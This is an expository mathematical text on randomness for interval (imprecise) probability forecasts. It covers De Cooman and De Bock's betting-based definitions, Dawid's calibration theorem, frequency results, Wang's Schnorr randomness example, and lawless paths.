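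When g depends on only a few outcomes, one can work backwards from the last of them. Let the forecast be [0.4, 0.6] throughout and let g pay 1 if exactly one of the first two outcomes is a 1. After a first 1, the second outcome has to be a 0, which has upper probability 0.6. After a first 0, it has to be a 1, which also has upper probability 0.6. The price is 0.6 in both situations, so it is also 0.6 at the start. Sceptic starts with 0.6, makes no bet on the first outcome and then stakes everything on the second outcome she needs. By the same reasoning, the lower probability is 0.4.

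These bounds are wider than those for a set of ordinary coins. If the same coin with some fixed probability r between 0.4 and 0.6 made both tosses, the probability of exactly one 1 would be 2r(1 − r), which lies between 0.48 and 0.5. It reaches 0.6 only if the second probability depends on the first outcome, being 0.4 after a 1 and 0.6 after a 0. This rule is a precise forecasting system compatible with the constant interval [0.4, 0.6], meaning that each of its forecasts lies inside the interval. A constant interval forecast thus allows precise systems whose forecasts change with every toss and depend on all earlier outcomes. Similarly, De Cooman and colleagues stress that an imprecise Markov chain also covers precise processes that are not Markov chains, that is, processes whose next step depends on more than the present state.

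If g depends only on the first n outcomes, its expected values under the compatible precise systems fill the closed interval from L_φ(g) to U_φ(g), the global expectations. For gambles on infinite paths, de Cooman and De Bock report that L_φ(g) and U_φ(g) are the tightest bounds on the measure-theoretic expectations under those systems. When φ is precise, the bounds coincide and the formula gives the ordinary expectation. The betting definition does not require any of the compatible systems to be the true one, so the formula applies equally to Fine's idea of a source without a true measure and to ignorance about which measure is true.

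Working backwards also takes much less computation than going through the compatible systems. A tree of ten tosses has 1,023 situations in which Forecaster makes a forecast. Choosing one end of the interval in each gives 2^1023 precise systems, while the backward calculation needs one small step per situation. If the next forecast depends only on the present state, as in a Markov chain, De Cooman and Hermans showed that the computation grows in proportion to the number of time steps.

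### "Almost surely" when probabilities are intervals

The upper probability of an event is the global upper expectation of the gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. An event is *null* for φ if its upper probability is zero, and a property holds *almost surely* if the paths without it form a null event. If every compatible precise system assigns an event a probability, the event is null exactly when all these probabilities are zero.

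De Cooman and colleagues also use a stricter notion. An event is *strictly null* if a single test supermartingale tends to infinity on every path in it. Every strictly null event is null, because Sceptic can scale the strategy down to start with any capital α above zero, and her capital will still eventually exceed 1 on all these paths. The upper probability of the event is therefore at most α for every such α, so it is zero.

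The converse can fail in a trivial way. If Forecaster announces the single probability 0 in some situation, tickets on a 1 are free there. The event that a 1 then follows is null, because Sceptic can collect on a free ticket without any starting capital. It is not strictly null, because her capital at that point is still finite and, whatever she does next, Reality always has an outcome on which she gains nothing. The event becomes strictly null only if Sceptic's capital may be infinite, and *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) works with supermartingales that can take infinite values.

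Several classical theorems still hold for interval probabilities, including Doob's convergence theorem: a supermartingale M that never falls below some fixed level converges to a finite number, except on a strictly null event. The proof gives a gambler a way to increase her capital without bound if M fails to converge. If M keeps moving from below some number a to above a larger number b, she can start copying its bets whenever it drops below a and stop when it rises above b, gaining at least b − a each time.

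De Cooman and Hermans proved a weak law of large numbers with explicit error bounds for a finite number of tosses. Suppose Forecaster buys one ticket on a 1 at every toss for his lower price of 0.4. The lower probability that his average gain after N tosses is at least −ε is no smaller than 1 − exp(−Nε²/4). For 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.05 this is about 0.998, so Forecaster should be nearly certain that the frequency of 1s will be at least 0.35. The later paper by De Cooman and colleagues has a strong law. Under the constant forecast [0.4, 0.6], the running frequency almost surely has no cluster point below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the same holds in any infinite subsequence that a selection rule selects. De Cooman and De Bock later sharpened this into a result about individual random paths.

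The strong law does not require the frequency to converge. A path whose frequency converges to 1/2 and one whose frequency swings across the whole interval both satisfy it. The betting account differs here from that of Walley and Fine, who treat unstable frequencies as the sign of an interval probability. In the betting account the interval limits what Sceptic can win, so a source can be more regular than the interval requires without contradicting it.

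Null events alone cannot define random paths, for the same reason that Ville's theorem could not. Under the constant forecast [0.4, 0.6], Sceptic can stake all her capital on either outcome and multiply it by 5/3 if she is right. For each path, some strategy bets correctly on every toss, so each path on its own is strictly null.

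## Defining randomness for interval forecasts, 2014 to 2021

Under a constant forecast such as 1/2 or [0.4, 0.6], if Sceptic may use any strategy, then for every path she has one that beats it. Like Church, Martin-Löf and Schnorr before them, De Cooman and De Bock dealt with this by allowing only countably many strategies. They reached their definition after a first attempt in a harder setting.

### From a 2016 draft to the 2021 article

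In late 2014 Gert de Cooman and the statistician Philip Dawid, who were both staying at Durham University, discussed how *prequential* forecasting might work with intervals. Dawid had developed this approach for precise forecasts. A forecaster announces each forecast only after seeing the outcomes so far, and others judge him only on the forecasts he actually made. De Bock joined the project in late 2015, and he and de Cooman wrote a prequential draft in May 2016 during a joint visit to the University of Strathclyde and Durham. They were trying to extend some of Vovk's results on precise forecasts to intervals. Vovk had published these results between 1987 and 2010, partly with Alexander Shen.

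Vovk pointed out several difficulties by email. De Cooman and De Bock resolved them by giving up the prequential setting for the time being and requiring Forecaster to fix an interval for every situation in advance. They did this work in Lugano in late 2016 and early 2017 and presented it at the ISIPTA conference in July 2017. Their 2017 paper covers only computable randomness, mainly because computable strategies cause fewer technical complications than lower semicomputable ones. Their 2018 public lecture, *Randomness and imprecision*, also gave the Martin-Löf and Schnorr versions.

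The full article took until 2021. De Cooman was a director of studies from 2016 to 2019, and both men were working mostly on another topic. They finished the conceptual part in Siracusa in January 2020 and wrote it up during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

The betting approach suited intervals better than Martin-Löf's tests did. A test covers a set of paths with situations whose total probability is small, but an interval forecast does not determine a single probability for each situation. A betting strategy needs only prices, which the interval gives directly. *Randomness and imprecision* (De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock, 2023) later extended the test-based definitions to intervals as well.

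### The definition

A *test process* is a non-negative process that starts at 1. De Cooman and De Bock choose a countable set A of allowed test processes, which must contain every computable test process that stays above zero and may contain others. Against a forecasting system φ, Sceptic may use the members of A that are supermartingales for φ, meaning those she can achieve by taking only bets that Forecaster offers.

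*A path is A-random for φ if every allowed test supermartingale for φ stays bounded on it.*

So for each strategy T there must be some number B that Sceptic's capital never exceeds along the path. B may differ between strategies and may be very large. For example, an algorithm with the first hundred outcomes of a path written into it can bet correctly a hundred times and then stop. Sceptic's capital becomes large but stays bounded, so these wins do not show that the path is non-random, and neither would any other finite run of wins.

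The set A limits Sceptic to a countable list of strategies, usually those that an algorithm can handle, and the forecasting system φ separately restricts Sceptic by determining the prices. φ need not be computable. If it is not, Sceptic's strategy must still respect Forecaster's prices in every situation, although the algorithm that runs the strategy may be unable to calculate them.

### Four choices of allowed strategies

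Martin-Löf randomness and computable randomness extend from precise to interval forecasts when A is the set of all lower semicomputable or all computable test processes, respectively. When φ is precise and computable, they agree with the classical notions, apart from a complication when a forecast is exactly 0 or 1. De Cooman and De Bock also define *weak Martin-Löf randomness*, which lies between the two. It uses supermartingale multipliers, the rules that give the factor by which Sceptic's capital changes after each outcome.

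| Notion | Strategies Sceptic may use | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | capital is lower semicomputable | capital grows without bound |
| Weak Martin-Löf | factors are lower semicomputable | capital grows without bound |
| Computable | capital is computable | capital grows without bound |
| Schnorr | capital is computable | capital passes a computable growing benchmark infinitely often |

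If an algorithm can approximate the factors from below, it can also approximate the capital from below by multiplying the approximations together. The reverse can fail. Suppose an algorithm has found that Sceptic has at least 1 in situation s and at least 1.4 in s1. The factor for a 1 is then estimated at 1.4. If the algorithm later finds that she has 2 in s, while her capital in s1 is exactly 1.4, the estimate drops to 0.7. Neither approximation of her capital fell, but their ratio did, so dividing them does not approximate the factor from below.

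This problem does not arise for computable strategies whose capital never reaches zero, because an algorithm that can calculate two positive numbers to any accuracy can do the same for their ratio. Every such strategy therefore has computable factors and is available under all four notions.

Under computable or Schnorr randomness, requiring Sceptic's capital never to reach zero doesn't change the paths on which she can succeed. Given a computable strategy T, she can bet with half of her money and keep the other half in reserve. Her capital is then (1 + T)/2, which is always at least 1/2 and grows without bound on exactly the same paths as T.

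For any path and any forecasting system, it follows that

Martin-Löf random ⇒ weakly Martin-Löf random ⇒ computably random ⇒ Schnorr random.

As with precise forecasts, no step to the right gives Sceptic a new way to succeed. For every permissible choice of A, an A-random path is also Schnorr random, because A always contains the strategies with a reserve.

Schnorr's definition is unaffected by whether the benchmark takes only whole numbers or any real values, and by whether Sceptic's capital must infinitely often reach the full benchmark or only some fixed fraction of it. Weak Martin-Löf randomness is useful mainly for proofs. De Cooman and De Bock proved a result about overlapping interval forecasts for weak Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness, but left the question open for Martin-Löf randomness.

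### Vacuous and wider forecasts

If Forecaster gives the interval [0,1] in every situation, no gamble he offers can increase Sceptic's capital, so it never rises above 1 on any path. Every path is therefore random for the vacuous forecasting system, including 0000... and 0101....

On this definition, randomness is a relation between a path and a forecasting system, not a property of the path alone. A Forecaster who commits himself to nothing cannot be wrong, so every path is random for at least one forecasting system.

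Widening a forecasting system's intervals preserves randomness. Let φ* be a forecasting system whose interval in every situation contains the interval that φ gives there. Widening an interval never gives Sceptic new gambles, so every strategy she can use against φ* is also available against φ. If a path is random for φ, every allowed strategy against φ stays bounded on it. The same is then true of every allowed strategy against φ*, so the path is also random for φ*. The argument works for all four notions of randomness in the table.

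Some paths are random for the precise forecasting system that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. No constant probability makes such a path random, but the constant interval [0.4, 0.6] does because it contains both forecasts.

### Playing against [0.4, 0.6]

Suppose Forecaster gives the interval [0.4, 0.6] for every toss. For each unit of her capital, Sceptic can buy one ticket at 0.6 that pays 1 if the toss is a 1 and nothing if it is a 0. Her capital is then multiplied by 1.4 after a 1 and by 0.4 after a 0. Forecaster offers this bet because the upper expectation of this factor is 0.6·1.4 + 0.4·0.4 = 1. Sceptic can bet on a 0 in the same way by selling one ticket at 0.4 for each unit of capital, and her capital is then multiplied by 1.4 after a 0 and by 0.4 after a 1.

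On the path 0101..., Sceptic can bet on 0 at odd places and on 1 at even places. She wins every bet, so after n tosses she has 1.4^n times her starting capital, or about 837 times after twenty tosses. Since 1.4^n is a computable benchmark that grows without bound, the path is not even Schnorr random for [0.4, 0.6].

If she instead staked everything each time, her capital would grow by a factor of 5/3 per toss and reach about 27,000 after twenty, but a single unexpected outcome would leave her with nothing. With the smaller stake, one wrong bet in twenty still leaves her with about 239. At that stake she needs to be right about 73% of the time to make money in the long run. If she lowers the stake, the required success rate falls towards, but never reaches, 60%, the price she pays for a ticket.

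Suppose Sceptic bets on a path that is random for the precise forecast 0.55, always buying one ticket per unit of capital. Under 0.55, her capital is multiplied each round by an expected factor of 0.55·1.4 + 0.45·0.4 = 0.95 if she always bets on 1, and 0.55·0.4 + 0.45·1.4 = 0.85 if she always bets on 0. If 11 of the first 20 outcomes are 1s, always betting on 1 leaves her with 1.4^11 × 0.4^9, or about 0.01, of her starting capital.

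She cannot do better in the long run by varying her stakes or by using what she has learned from earlier outcomes. Let a and b be the factors for a 1 and for a 0 that she chooses in some situation. Forecaster's prices require

0.4·a + 0.6·b ≤ 1 and 0.6·a + 0.4·b ≤ 1.

Because 0.55 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, we have 0.55·a + 0.45·b ≤ 1. Any bet she may make against the interval is therefore also allowed against the precise forecast 0.55. Since the path is random for 0.55, her capital stays bounded on it under every strategy allowed against the interval. This holds for every such path, not just typically.

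The same reasoning applies to any path that is random for a constant probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A path can therefore be random for an interval even though its frequency of 1s converges to a single number. For computable, weak Martin-Löf and Martin-Löf randomness, the long-run frequencies of 1s, including those in subsequences that a computable selection rule picks out, must lie within the interval but need not cover all of it.

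### Almost every path is random

De Cooman and De Bock proved that every forecasting system φ has random paths, and that almost all paths are random for φ, meaning that the set of paths that are not random for φ has upper probability zero.

The proof combines all of Sceptic's strategies into one. There are only countably many allowed test supermartingales for φ, so one can list them as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Sceptic divides her starting capital of 1 among them, with 1/2 for T₁, 1/4 for T₂, 1/8 for T₃ and so on. Her total capital is

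F = ½·T₁ + ¼·T₂ + ⅛·T₃ + ...

If a path is not random, at least one of these strategies grows without bound on it, and so F does too.

She then picks a target, say 1,000. As soon as F reaches it, she stops betting and gives away anything above 1,000. Her capital is still a test supermartingale for φ, and it ends at exactly 1,000 on every non-random path. If she scales everything down by a factor of 1,000, she starts with 0.001 and ends with 1 on each of these paths. The upper probability of the non-random paths cannot exceed any starting capital that guarantees 1 on all of them, so it is at most 0.001. Since she can set the target as high as she likes, the upper probability is zero.

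In general, no algorithm can carry out this combined strategy. For example, an algorithm cannot always tell whether a given program describes a test supermartingale for φ. The proof still works because the global upper expectation takes all supermartingales into account, not just the allowed ones. The proof requires only that A is countable, so the theorem still holds if any countable list of non-computable strategies is added to A. For computable randomness, De Cooman and De Bock (2017) state a slightly stronger version, in which a single test supermartingale tends to infinity on all the non-random paths.

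Every forecasting system must therefore have at least one random path, because otherwise the set of all paths would have upper probability zero, and its upper probability is 1. In each situation, the upper expectation of Sceptic's next capital is at least the smaller of its two possible values, so at least one of the two outcomes leaves her no richer than before. Reality can keep choosing such outcomes. On the resulting path Sceptic's capital never exceeds what she started with, so she cannot guarantee a capital of 1 if she starts with less than 1. In *Randomness and Imprecision*, a short overview of their results, De Cooman and De Bock (2021) treat the existence of a random path for every forecasting system as a kind of converse to the result on vacuous forecasts, which shows that every path is random for some forecasting system.

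An event that is null for the constant interval [0.4, 0.6] has probability zero under every compatible precise system, so the theorem covers a wide range of sources. Suppose the chance of a 1 changes from toss to toss, perhaps depending on all earlier outcomes in a way no algorithm can follow, but always stays between 0.4 and 0.6. With probability one, the source will produce a path that is random for [0.4, 0.6]. Sceptic cannot get rich without limit on such a path at these prices, even if she knows the chances stay within this range.

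De Cooman and De Bock present the theorem as a strong form of a 1982 result by Dawid. Dawid showed that a forecaster who uses precise probabilities consistently must be certain that he will be *well calibrated*, meaning, for instance, that it will rain on about 30% of the days for which he gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a Forecaster who uses intervals is almost sure, according to his own forecasts, that Sceptic will not become infinitely rich at his expense.

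The theorem holds for every forecasting system, so it does not show that Forecaster's forecasts are good. A Forecaster who gives probability 0.9 at every toss of a fair coin is also almost sure that Sceptic cannot beat him, but he is wrong, because a fair coin almost surely produces a path on which she can. The theorem shows that the definition of randomness is consistent with the upper probabilities that the same forecasts imply.

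### Prices at the very end of the interval

When Forecaster says [0.4, 0.6], Sceptic can buy tickets at exactly 0.6. In Walley's theory, however, the upper end of the interval is only the infimum of the prices at which Forecaster will sell, so he will sell at any price above 0.6 but may refuse to sell at 0.6 itself. If he refuses, Sceptic can no longer use the factors 1.4 and 0.4.

De Cooman and De Bock showed that this makes no difference to which paths are random. For any test supermartingale T, let n be the number of outcomes in the situation s, and put

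T′(s) = ½·[T(s) + 1/(n + 1)].

In the new strategy, Sceptic bets with half of her capital as before and gives away the other half bit by bit: 1/4 at the first toss, 1/12 at the second, 1/24 at the third and so on, for a total of at most 1/2. Because she gives something away at every toss, the upper expectation of her gain is strictly below zero each time, and she can accept prices slightly worse than the ends of the interval. Her capital is always at least half of T, so it still grows without bound wherever T does. The new strategy is computable or lower semicomputable whenever T is, and it passes a computable benchmark on the same paths as T. Weak Martin-Löf randomness needs a slightly different adjustment, with the same result.

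### Finite capital and forecasts of exactly 0 or 1

Some earlier definitions for precise forecasts, including those of Schnorr and of Vovk and Shen, let Sceptic's capital become infinite, but De Cooman and De Bock require it to stay finite in every situation. The two approaches can differ only when a forecast is exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose that Sceptic has finite capital in situation s and would have infinite capital after a 1. If the upper probability of a 1 is positive, the upper expectation of her next capital is infinite, so Forecaster does not offer the bet. If the forecast is exactly 0, the upper expectation depends only on her capital after a 0, because 0 times infinity is 0 by the usual convention. Tickets on a 1 are then free, and she can take infinitely many. The same holds for bets on a 0 when the forecast is exactly 1.

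In one example, Forecaster gives a 1 probability 0 at the first toss and 1/2 at every later toss, and the path starts with a 1 and continues like a Martin-Löf random path for a fair coin. If Sceptic's capital may be infinite, she takes infinitely many free tickets at the first toss, and the path is not random. If her capital must stay finite, she can take only finitely many. She then faces a fair coin, and no allowed strategy makes her capital grow without bound on this path, so the path is random for these forecasts despite its first outcome.

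The constant forecast 0 shows how much can depend on this choice. If capital may be infinite, the only path that is random for this forecast is 0000.... If it must stay finite, the random paths are exactly those with finitely many 1s. Sceptic's capital cannot rise after a 0, so it stays bounded once the last 1 has occurred. If there are infinitely many 1s, she can bet so that her capital stays the same after a 0 and is multiplied by n after a 1 at place n, because the tickets are free. After each 1, her capital is at least the number of tosses so far, so the path is not even Schnorr random.

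De Cooman and De Bock find it unfortunate that, if infinite capital is allowed, a single outcome can decide whether an infinite path is random. Their rule fits the rest of the theory, where most properties concern the long run. However, it makes the path 1000... random for the constant forecast 0, although Forecaster gave the first outcome probability zero. This path is not random under Martin-Löf's tests, because the single situation 1 covers it and has probability zero.

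The disagreement does not extend to intervals that merely include 0 or 1. If Forecaster says [0, 0.1], a ticket on a 1 costs 0.1, and Sceptic can multiply her capital by at most ten when a 1 occurs.

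## How frequencies behave along a random sequence, 1982 to 2021

Von Mises defined randomness by frequencies, whereas De Cooman and De Bock define it by what Sceptic can win. A theorem connects the two approaches by showing that, when the interval forecast is constant, the long-run frequencies along a random path lie inside it. The theorem has its origins in a result about weather forecasters.

### Dawid's calibration theorem

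In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what a forecaster should expect of his own record. Each day the forecaster states the probability of rain tomorrow, knowing the weather up to today. A critic selects some of the days to check. The critic may use everything known today, including the forecast, but not tomorrow's weather, when deciding whether to include tomorrow. Among the selected days up to day k, let r_k be the proportion with rain and a_k the average forecast. Dawid proved that if the forecaster takes all his forecasts from one probability distribution, then under that distribution r_k − a_k tends to zero with probability one, as long as the critic selects infinitely many days.

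A critic tests calibration in the usual sense by selecting the days with forecasts close to one value, such as 30%. Other selections can be harder to pass. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who treats the weather as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and so forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.8 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one. Half of all days are then rainy, his forecasts settle near 0.5, and they pass the usual calibration test. But a critic who selects only the days after rain finds that it rains on 80% of them.

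The proof adds up the forecaster's errors, dividing the error on the i-th selected day by i. Each error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Given the past, each term of the sum has expected value zero and variance at most 1/(4i²), so the variance of the sum never exceeds about 0.41. The sum is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges with probability one. A standard lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors tends to zero.

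Dawid regarded his theorem as bad news for the theory of coherence, which requires only that a person's probabilities never commit him to a sure loss. Suppose that it has rained on 80% of the many days for which the forecaster said 50%. He would like to correct his next forecast, but he already took this record into account when he worked it out, and under his distribution the record is still a fluke. If he corrects the forecast, he abandons his distribution. Dawid thought that the forecaster should do so, just as a statistician drops a model that fails, but conceded that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

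In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the Carnegie Mellon statistician Joseph Kadane answered that coherence is only a mild demand for consistency, since even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no other is coherent. He also pointed out that no finite record determines what a limit will be. Whether a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the case of a forecaster who does not learn the earlier outcomes. If the order of the events makes no difference to him, he expects to be well calibrated only if he regards them as independent.

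Dawid had thought it doubtful but not impossible that some distribution could correct itself well enough to stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none can. Whatever the forecasting method, the probability of rain could always differ from the forecast, for example by being 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3 and 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7. The forecaster would still be certain of his calibration, but the observed frequencies would not match his forecasts.

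### Calibration with intervals

De Cooman and De Bock extended Dawid's theorem to forecasting systems that give intervals. Almost surely, according to Forecaster's own upper probabilities, the frequency of rain on the selected days stays between the average lower end and the average upper end of the intervals for those days, up to an error that tends to zero. If Forecaster says [0.2, 0.4] on half of the selected days and [0.5, 0.8] on the other half, the averages are 0.35 and 0.6, and he must be certain that the frequency will not keep returning to 0.65.

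The theorem covers every gamble on the next outcome, not only a ticket on rain. If Forecaster buys the same gamble at his lower expectation on each day the critic selects, the lower limit of his average gain is almost surely at least zero. As in Dawid's theorem, the critic need not use an algorithm to select the days.

Interval forecasts reduce what Forecaster has to be certain of, but they do not remove Dawid's difficulty. If he forecasts [0.2, 0.4] every day, he gives upper probability zero to rain having a long-run frequency of 0.6, however much rain he has already seen. He can avoid any such certainty only by giving the vacuous forecast [0,1].

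### The theorem for a single path

A statement that holds almost surely allows for exceptions, and it does not tell anyone whether a particular path is one of them. De Cooman and De Bock removed the exceptions by assuming that the path is random. Take a path that is computably random for the constant interval [p, q], or random in either of the two stricter senses, Martin-Löf and weak Martin-Löf. Let a selection rule, which is by definition an algorithm, pick infinitely many places on it, and let r_n be the frequency of 1s among the first n outcomes that it picks. Then

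p ≤ lim inf r_n ≤ lim sup r_n ≤ q,

where lim inf r_n and lim sup r_n are the lowest and the highest value to which r_n keeps coming back arbitrarily closely.

If the interval is a single probability, the two limits coincide, so the frequency converges to that probability in every such subsequence. This is Church's version of von Mises's second condition. If the interval is wider, the frequency may or may not converge. For example, the block path is random for [0.4, 0.6], but its running frequency never converges. Randomness for an interval is therefore compatible with both conditions of the early frequentist models, unstable frequencies in the whole sequence and different frequencies in different subsequences.

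The converse of the theorem fails even for the forecast 1/2, as Ville's path shows. The frequency condition is therefore a weaker notion of randomness, which *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* studies under the name Church randomness for an interval.

### How Sceptic profits from a wrong frequency

The proof constructs a strategy that makes Sceptic rich if the frequency keeps leaving the interval. The idea goes back to Shafer and Vovk. For example, the forecast could be [0.4, 0.6] and the frequency of 1s at the selected places could return to 0.7 or more infinitely often, even if it falls back in between.

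Sceptic bets only at the selected places. At each of them she buys 0.05 tickets on a 1 for every unit of her capital, at Forecaster's price of 0.6. Her capital is multiplied by 1 + 0.05·0.4 = 1.02 after a 1 and by 1 − 0.05·0.6 = 0.97 after a 0. Forecaster offers this bet, since 0.6·1.02 + 0.4·0.97 = 1. After n selected places, her capital is

1.02^(number of 1s) × 0.97^(number of 0s).

To bound it from below, write each factor as 1 + x, where x = 0.05·(X − 0.6) and X is the outcome. For every x above −1/2, the natural logarithm satisfies ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x². Now add up over the n selected places. When the frequency is at least 0.7, the sum of the x is 0.05·n·(r_n − 0.6), which is at least 0.005n. No x is larger than 0.05 in absolute value, so the sum of the x² is at most 0.0025n. The logarithm of her capital is therefore at least 0.005n − 0.0025n, and her capital is at least

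exp(0.0025n)

at every n where the frequency is 0.7 or more. The bound passes 1,000 at about n = 2,763, and there are infinitely many such n, so her capital has no upper limit. The rule and the two factors are computable and her capital never reaches zero, so the strategy is available to her under every notion of randomness that De Cooman and De Bock define. The path is not computably random for [0.4, 0.6].

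The bound is cautious. At a frequency of exactly 0.7, Sceptic's capital grows by about 0.47% per selected place and reaches 1,000 after about 1,460 places. If she bought a quarter of a ticket per unit of capital, each selected place would multiply her capital by 1.1 or 0.85, and she would need only about 385 places. With the smaller stake, the same short estimate works for any gamble and any forecasts.

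She does not have to know when the frequency will be high, because her capital depends only on how many 1s and 0s she has seen, not on their order. Suppose the frequency is 0.7 after 10,000 selected places, when she has about 3 × 10^20. A run of 4,000 zeros then lowers the frequency to 0.5 and her capital to less than 10^(−32). If a run of about 9,300 ones then brings the frequency back to 0.7, she has more than 10^47. The definition of randomness requires her capital to stay bounded, so a path on which these swings continue forever violates it, even though her capital falls close to zero infinitely often.

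The same calculation gives a guarantee for finite records. Sceptic starts with 1, so the upper probability that her capital ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. Therefore, if Forecaster always gives the interval [0.4, 0.6], the upper probability that the selected frequency is ever 0.7 or more from the 2,764th selected place onwards is at most 0.001.

For smaller deviations, Sceptic stakes less and waits longer. If the frequency keeps returning to 0.6 + ε, she buys ε/2 tickets per unit of capital, and the bound becomes exp(ε²n/4). For ε = 0.01, the bound takes about 276,000 selected places to pass 1,000, a hundred times as many as for ε = 0.1. If the upper limit of the frequency is above 0.6, the frequency keeps returning to 0.6 + ε for some positive fraction ε, and the strategy for this ε succeeds. Sceptic succeeds against frequencies below 0.4 in the same way, by selling tickets at 0.4.

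The strategy uses Forecaster's prices, so an algorithm can carry it out only if it can calculate them. For forecasts that vary between situations, De Cooman and De Bock therefore assume that the forecasting system is computable. They are convinced that a much weaker assumption would be enough, but not that it can be dropped altogether. For a constant interval [p, q], they need no computability assumption. If no algorithm can approximate one of its endpoints, the interval can be replaced by a slightly wider one with rational endpoints. The path is also random for the wider interval, so its selected frequencies stay within that interval. Because the widening can be arbitrarily small, they also stay within [p, q].

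### Schnorr randomness and Wang's example

A path fails to be Schnorr random only if Sceptic's capital passes some computable, growing benchmark infinitely often. In the proof above, her capital is at least exp(0.0025·g(n)) at infinitely many tosses n, where g(n) is the number of places the rule has selected among the first n. If the rule uses only the number of the place, as in "take every third toss", then g(n) is computable and exp(0.0025·g(n)) is such a benchmark, so the frequencies on a Schnorr random path also stay in the interval. If the rule uses earlier outcomes, g(n) depends on the path, which is not computable in general, and the argument no longer works.

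The conclusion can fail too, even for a fair coin. In the Heidelberg doctoral thesis *Randomness and Complexity*, Wang (1996) constructed a path that is Schnorr random for the forecast 1/2 and a selection rule that picks out 1111... from it.

Wang built the path together with a computable betting strategy F. The construction uses a list of all pairs of programs in which one program is supposed to compute a betting strategy and the other a benchmark. Some of these programs never finish or compute something else, and no algorithm can decide which pairs are genuine. Wang stored the answers in the path, where the outcome at certain places is 1 if the next pair on the list is genuine and 0 if it is not. F reads these outcomes without betting on them. It then waits until the benchmarks of all the pairs marked genuine so far are far above its own capital, stakes everything on a 1, and reads another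 answer at the next toss.

Wang sets the outcome to 1 whenever F bets, so F's capital doubles each time and grows without bound. While F is waiting, he chooses each outcome so that a weighted sum of the capital of all the genuine strategies does not rise. This sum can therefore increase only at the tosses where F bets and the tosses right after them, and it can at most double at each. Since F bets so rarely, the capital of each genuine strategy eventually stays below its own benchmark, and the path is Schnorr random. It is not computably random, because the computable strategy F succeeds on it.

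The selection rule selects the tosses on which F is about to bet. These all come up 1, so the frequency of 1s among them is 1 rather than 1/2. F's capital after n tosses is 2^g(n). No algorithm can compute g(n) here, because otherwise 2^g(n) would be a computable benchmark and the path would not be Schnorr random.

Wang concluded that Schnorr randomness fits intuition less well than Martin-Löf or computable randomness. De Cooman and De Bock reply that the problem may be the requirement on selection rules. If a rule counts only when an algorithm can also list the places it selects on the path in question, the frequency theorem holds for Schnorr random paths as well. Anyone who criticises Schnorr randomness because of Wang's example would then have to explain why this restriction is unreasonable.

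Taken literally, the restriction is stricter than the proof requires. It excludes the rule "take every toss that comes right after a 1", since a list of the places after 1s would reveal the path. The proof only requires g(n) to stay above some computable function that grows without bound. On a path that is Schnorr random for [0.4, 0.6], more than a third of the first n outcomes are 1s once n is large, so the rule selects more than about n/3 places and its frequencies stay in the interval. The only rules still not covered are those like Wang's, whose selections become so rare that no algorithm can guarantee any rate for them.

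Wang's gambler makes the kind of gains that Schnorr did not want to count. Readers who agree with von Mises that no gambling system should work will side with Wang, because F never loses a bet.

Church's condition does not imply Schnorr randomness either. Wang notes that every Schnorr random path obeys the law of the iterated logarithm, but Ville's path satisfies Church's condition and violates that law.

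### Lawful paths

According to Forecaster's own upper probabilities, almost all paths are random for his forecasts. But random paths are rare under another way of comparing the sizes of sets of paths, which ignores probabilities. The argument comes from *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness* (1998) by Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky, who had considered defining a random sequence as one that obeys no law.

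They call a path *lawful* if some algorithm, given any situation on the path, returns a finite list of longer situations that extend it. The path must go through one of the listed situations, and at least one other path through the given situation must go through none of them. A path that is not lawful is *lawless*. The path 0101... is lawful, since the algorithm can return a list containing only the given situation extended by the next outcome.

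Fair coin tosses also produce lawful paths, which is why Muchnik and colleagues rejected lawlessness as a definition of randomness. If the frequency of 1s converges to 1/2, it stays above 0.4 from some toss N onwards. Given a situation of length m ≥ N, the algorithm lists all its extensions of length 3m that contain at least 1.2m ones. The path goes through one of them. The list excludes the extension with only 0s after toss m, because it contains at most m ones. For the finitely many situations shorter than N, the algorithm stores the right outcomes.

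De Cooman and De Bock noticed that the argument does not need the frequency to converge. On a path that is random for [0.4, 0.6], the frequency of 1s stays below 0.7 from some toss onwards. Given a long enough situation of length m, the algorithm lists its extensions of length 4m in which the frequency of 1s is below 0.7. Each of these contains more than 1.2m zeros, so the list excludes the extension with only 1s after toss m, which has at most m. If the upper end of the interval is 0.99, the frequency eventually stays below 0.995, and the algorithm lists extensions of length 200m instead. If the upper end is 1 but the lower end is above 0, the same argument works with 0s and 1s exchanged. Only [0,1] puts no limit on the frequency at either end, so every path that is random for any other constant interval is lawful. On a lawless path, the frequency of 1s therefore keeps returning arbitrarily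 close to both 0 and 1.

This also holds for Schnorr random paths. The proof uses the frequency of the whole path, and the rule that selects every toss does not depend on the outcomes.

### Few by one standard, almost all by another

A set of paths is *nowhere dense* if every situation can be extended to one that no path in the set goes through. For example, the set of paths on which the frequency of 1s never exceeds 0.7 after toss 100 is nowhere dense, because any situation can be followed by enough 1s to bring the frequency above 0.7 after toss 100. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets.

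Meagre sets are small in the sense that they can never contain all paths. If a meagre set is the union of nowhere dense sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, we can extend the empty situation to one that no path in A₁ goes through, extend that to one that no path in A₂ goes through, and so on. The resulting path belongs to none of the sets. The same construction can start from any situation, so every situation has a path through it that lies outside the meagre set.

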